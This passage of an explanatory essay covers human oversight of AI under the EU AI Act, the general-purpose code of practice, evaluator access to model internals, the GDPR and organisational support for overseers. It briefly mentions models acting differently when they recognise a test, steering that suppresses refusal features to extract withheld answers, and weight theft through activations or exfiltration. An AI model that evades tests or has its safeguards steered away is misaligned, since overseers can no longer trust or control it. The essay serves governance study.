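Points (a) to (c) are about understanding. Point (c) comes closest to a rule about internals, but it mentions interpretation tools only as an example, and because it refers to "available" tools, a provider doesn't have to create any. Point (d) covers only the output, so it lets a recruiter overturn one applicant's rejection but gives her no means of changing how the software calculates the next score.

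Point (e) uses the word "intervene" but lists interruption as an alternative, so a provider could argue that a stop button is enough. The article doesn't require the system to stay active in the background or return to normal afterwards, which Herrmann considers essential to an intervention.

Article 14 does not expressly require access to weights or activations. Someone could still argue that effective oversight requires this access when the overseer has no other way to detect a serious fault. This argument is weak for hiring software, because an auditor can test for gender bias by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's gender. It is stronger for a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test.

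Paragraph 5 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this rule for police, migration, border and asylum authorities if applying it would be disproportionate.

No company has to comply with Article 14 yet. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) describes the amending regulation of 8 July 2026, published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates. The high-risk rules, including Article 14, apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

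One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies for them in 2023, but the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management, so providers still have no official standard for effective oversight.

Much will depend on how authorities test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. Suppose two hiring systems both have a stop button, a manual and an override. An examiner includes 20 wrongly rejected applicants among 200 applications. Recruiters using one system reverse 3 of those rejections, and those using the other reverse 14. Both systems would pass a checklist, so authorities would need an experiment to find the difference.

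### Evaluators of general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter matters only to the few providers of the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed there would be 5 to 15 such providers.

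Unlike Article 14, the text on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page explicitly mentions model internals. Signatories promise to give their evaluation teams adequate access to the model, including, "as appropriate", activations, gradients, the raw scores behind each output, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Under the code, 20 business days is enough time for most evaluations.

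Signatories must give qualified outside evaluators adequate access on the same terms. They don't need outside evaluators if the model is similar to or safer than one already judged safe, or if they search properly and find nobody suitable. *Expanding External Access* criticises the code for not saying what "appropriate" access means in practice. A developer could give its own team access to activations, decide that a chat interface is appropriate for outsiders, and claim to have followed the code.

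The code also provides for independent testing after release. Evaluators get free access to the most capable version on the market, its written reasoning and a version with few safeguards. The provider may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings, and can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. This part of the code doesn't mention activations, so a provider could probably comply by giving evaluators an ordinary programming interface.

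The European Commission can demand much more. Its *Article 92* lets its AI Office evaluate general-purpose models to check compliance or investigate large-scale risks, and providers that refuse access face fines. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists what the Commission can request, including the weights, the source code and access to "inspect and modify the system state" while interacting with the model. The Commission can also ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have, and can have the provider switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators do.

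This regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page. It covers the methods auditors use on activations, such as ablation and steering. Each request must suit the purpose of the evaluation, and the power belongs to the Commission and the independent experts it appoints. The regulation does not give recruiters or doctors access to the internals of the systems they oversee every day.

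### Meaningful human intervention under the GDPR

With some exceptions, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, forbids decisions about a person "based solely on automated processing" if they have legal or similarly significant effects on that person. A bank that uses software to refuse loans therefore has a reason to involve an employee. European guidelines warn that a company can't avoid the rule by inventing human involvement or by making it a token gesture.

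*Meaningful Human Intervention*, a draft guide that the Dutch data protection authority (AP) published for consultation in March 2025, discusses what counts as meaningful intervention. In one example, an algorithm marks a warehouse employee as an underperformer because he clocked in late, and the person checking the case sees that he had a dentist's appointment. If she could not take such facts into account, the decision might still count as solely automated.

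AP asks organisations whether the people who check decisions can disregard, add to or correct the algorithm's data. Correcting data for a single case is level 3 in Herrmann's taxonomy, so AP's question covers more than a veto.

In other examples, the person checking is under pressure. An algorithm rates a job applicant's leadership at 9 based on a cover letter, and an experienced interviewer who disagrees begins to doubt herself because she can't put her own impression into a number. In another, a firm that assesses claims for insurers tells its staff not to decide in the customer's favour too often. A better interface might help the interviewer, but it wouldn't remove the conflict of interest in the insurance case. AP also warns that people bring their own biases and that algorithms judge some factors better than people do.

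The draft links this to internals in one place. AP considers meaningful intervention easier to organise for algorithms that follow written rules than for machine learning, whose results are harder to explain. AP adds in a footnote that techniques for interpreting neural networks may eventually provide enough insight. If they do, a bank with access to its model's internals could more easily show that its employees' checks are meaningful.

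### Gates and switches

The AI Act and the GDPR both call for human involvement, but they give the person different roles. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish these roles by whether the system would produce a decision without her. Her involvement is constitutive if it wouldn't, and corrective if the system decides by default and she can prevent, change or override the result.

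Software that needs a person's approval before it acts can look almost the same on a screen as software that only gives the person time to object. Suppose a clerk goes home with 50 proposed loan refusals unread. The next morning, the applicants are still waiting if the software needed her approval, but they have been refused if it only gave her two hours to object.

Baum and Laux think the wording of the GDPR's Article 22 naturally calls for a gate, whereas oversight under Article 14 of the AI Act is a form of switch. They argue that a good switch may protect people better than a poor gate. A clerk who approves every decision without reading it does not oversee any of them. To count as an overseer in their sense, she must be prepared for the task, able to monitor the system, and able to reduce risks substantially by intervening.

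The distinction also brings out several things that the rules leave unclear.

By Baum and Laux's definition, the two people who must confirm a biometric match are gates rather than overseers, even though the rule is in an article on oversight. The GDPR uses "human intervention" for both roles, to mean either a person's part in making the decision or a person's review of an automated decision that one of the exceptions allowed. A company that provides one does not necessarily provide the other.

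A person's role in a decision depends on where the decision begins and ends. A car may need its driver's approval to change lanes but choose its own route unless she objects, so she is a gate for the first process and a switch for the second. In credit scoring, one company may calculate a score and a bank may then decide on the loan. Baum and Laux cite a ruling by the EU's highest court, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing the score can itself be an automated decision. In that case, even an attentive bank clerk may be involved too late to count as taking part in the decision.

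Baum and Laux distinguish human interventions by when they happen. A person can intervene before a decision takes effect, review past decisions to improve later ones, or set limits in advance. Nobody can correct a car's emergency braking while it happens, but someone can adjust its sensitivity beforehand. Article 14 doesn't specify when such limits are enough. Baum and Laux's scheme also has no clear place for a clerk who reverses a single loan refusal two weeks later.

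It is logically possible for one person to both help make decisions and oversee them, but that person may lack the distance needed for oversight. Baum and Laux suggest that others in the organisation review patterns and compliance, and that the software flag where the person's judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

Suppressing a component inside a model would count as corrective, since Baum and Laux include the AI system itself among the things an overseer can act on. Whether the overseer needs this ability depends on how much risk she has to remove, and they acknowledge that nobody has an objective measure of "safe enough". Displays of the model's internals could also make her less independent. Baum and Laux describe an intensive care doctor whose sense of danger has gradually come to follow the warning system. A doctor who reads the system's features all day may be in the same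 position, so she would still need evidence from outside the system.

### Stopping a model mid-task

Companies' promises have mostly been about stopping AI systems. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*). The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept being shut down and fail at a task rather than get around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

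In October, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared advanced models to powerful insiders who might make mistakes or be compromised. According to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (2026), he wants an authorised person to be able to stop a model at any point during a task.

The code describes how a model should behave when someone stops it, but that behavior depends on training and could fail. Nadella's demand is about a person's power over the model, which a company can secure with external controls, such as cutting off the model's computing power or its access to other systems.

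Stopping an AI system is a crude way to correct one mistake. Suppose an AI agent is moving 10,000 customer records to a new database and begins to merge customers who share a name. If an employee stops it after 6,000 records, the company has two incomplete databases. If she can intervene, she can hold back the records with shared names, let the agent move the rest, and decide about the held records herself. To stop the agent, she needs only a switch and the authority to use it, but to intervene she also needs to see what the agent is doing wrong and have a control for that part of the task.

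Neither the stop nor this intervention involves the model's internals. Someone who wants to know why the agent merged the records may need to inspect them, but a right to stop the agent doesn't give her that access.

### Reasons to limit access

Developers have good reasons not to let everyone read and change a model's internals. The most serious is the risk of theft, because a developer can't get a stolen copy back. The code of practice requires signatories to keep a register of every device that stores unreleased weights, encrypt the weights, limit who can access them, and check the backgrounds of employees and contractors who might gain access. It also suggests limiting how fast data can leave the system. A thief could copy a 5-terabyte model in about 11 hours at one gigabit per second, but would need almost 16 years at 10 kilobytes per second.

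Remote access can help, because an auditor can work with the activations without downloading the weights. The code allows access through a programming interface, on the developer's premises, or on hardware the developer supplies.

A strict limit on transfer speed also slows honest auditors. If a model has 80 layers and each layer produces 8,000 two-byte numbers per token, the activations for 10,000 tokens come to 12.8 gigabytes. At 10 kilobytes per second, transferring them would take about 15 days.

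Activations can also reveal weights. For example, the neuron with two incoming connections passed on 2 for the inputs 6 and 1, and 1 for the inputs 2 and 0. The first weight must be 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5 from the second case, so the other must be 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −1 from the first. An outsider who sees enough inputs and outputs of a layer can calculate thousands of weights this way, although the other steps in a real network make the calculation harder. A safer service would let the auditor run any analysis on the activations but send back only the results, such as how often an edit changed the answer. It could also limit how many raw values she can take away.

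Even if the weights are secure, someone who can steer a model remotely can suppress the features that make it refuse dangerous requests, much as Anthropic's researchers did when they got withheld answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The developer has to control edits as well as protect the weights. It could allow only vetted auditors to make any edit, and offer customers a list of approved edits while still filtering the output. The list would have to leave out some useful edits, because suppressing a feature that causes needless refusals may also allow harmful answers.

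Contracts and penalties protect trade secrets better against a known auditor than against an anonymous thief. The Commission's experts must keep what they learn confidential, follow security protocols and declare their interests. Before appointing an expert, the Commission also examines the expert's ties to AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. These rules take time and exclude some capable people, but they let outsiders see internals that a company wouldn't publish.

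The risk from untrained users is more a reason for better design than for secrecy. Even among machine-learning specialists, most who tried SemanticLens misunderstood what its sliders changed. A nurse should not have to choose among thousands of features. She could have a few tested controls that apply to one case and then expire, while the hospital's specialists have wider access and record what they change.

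These reasons matter less for some models. The code exempts a model from its security commitment if people can already download a more capable one. Once a developer publishes the weights, neither remote access nor a list of approved edits restricts anyone who runs a copy.

### Backing from the organisation

A worker may have all the controls she needs and still not use them. Thomas Herrmann and Sabine Pfeiffer argued in 2023 that keeping a human in the loop works only if the organisation is in the loop too. Their main example was maintenance warnings. Herrmann expects that many employees will reject a warning only if their organisation backs them.

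The invented example of the plant operator and the pump shows why. Of the 40 alarms in a year, 28 were false. If she obeys a false alarm, the company pays for a needless repair and nobody blames her. If she rejects a correct one, the pump fails and she is held responsible. She is safest if she obeys all 40 alarms, even if her own judgement would have saved the company most of the needless repairs.

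Workers in *From Tool to Agent* (2026) described similar pressure after AI took over part of a manager's role. They felt that its outputs were presumed correct and that departing from them had negative consequences. Previously, they could question their human managers and negotiate exceptions. They had fewer of these conversations after the change, and one worker missed the contact with managers and colleagues.

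Herrmann's account of what organisations should do comes down to rules, training and records.

- Rules state who may start which kind of intervention, under what conditions, and who else has to know. The operator might be allowed to postpone a repair for 48 hours if a spare pump is ready, but need a second opinion if the pump cools a reactor. The rules also have to change when laws, contracts or the software change.
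- Training prepares people to judge the system's results and gives them practice in rejecting or adjusting them. Team leaders have to support this in daily work, because permission alone doesn't make anyone competent or confident.
- Records of interventions and their reasons let teams and supervisors discuss each case together, and let managers check whether interventions expired too early or too late.

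If managers use the log to find someone to blame, workers will stop intervening, or will intervene without recording it. The operator needs a rule that managers will judge her by what she knew at the time. If she inspected the pump, wrote down why it looked sound and had a spare ready, she acted properly even if the pump failed the next day.

Colleagues can also provide support. Herrmann (2024), in *Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI*, suggests that people help explain an AI system to one another and that teams find ways to reduce the workload of overseeing it. An operator who doesn't understand a warning may get more help from a colleague who has seen 50 like it than from a list of features.

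The evidence for these measures is limited. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) explains that Herrmann and Pfeiffer developed their idea from one case, in which they identified ten types of organisational practice. They then compared it with published work on AI in medical imaging. This is good reason to think the practices matter, but it doesn't measure how much more often workers correct a wrong result when they have such backing.

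A right to reject individual results would also give workers only part of what they want. Workers in *From Tool to Agent* needed to challenge patterns, such as who keeps getting the worst shifts, and to see the criteria and data behind them. A driver can refuse a bad shift, but she can't tell from her own schedule whether the software treats all part-time drivers this way. To let workers challenge such patterns, the company has to combine the records of many cases, let workers or their representatives see them, and give someone the access and authority to find the cause and change the system.
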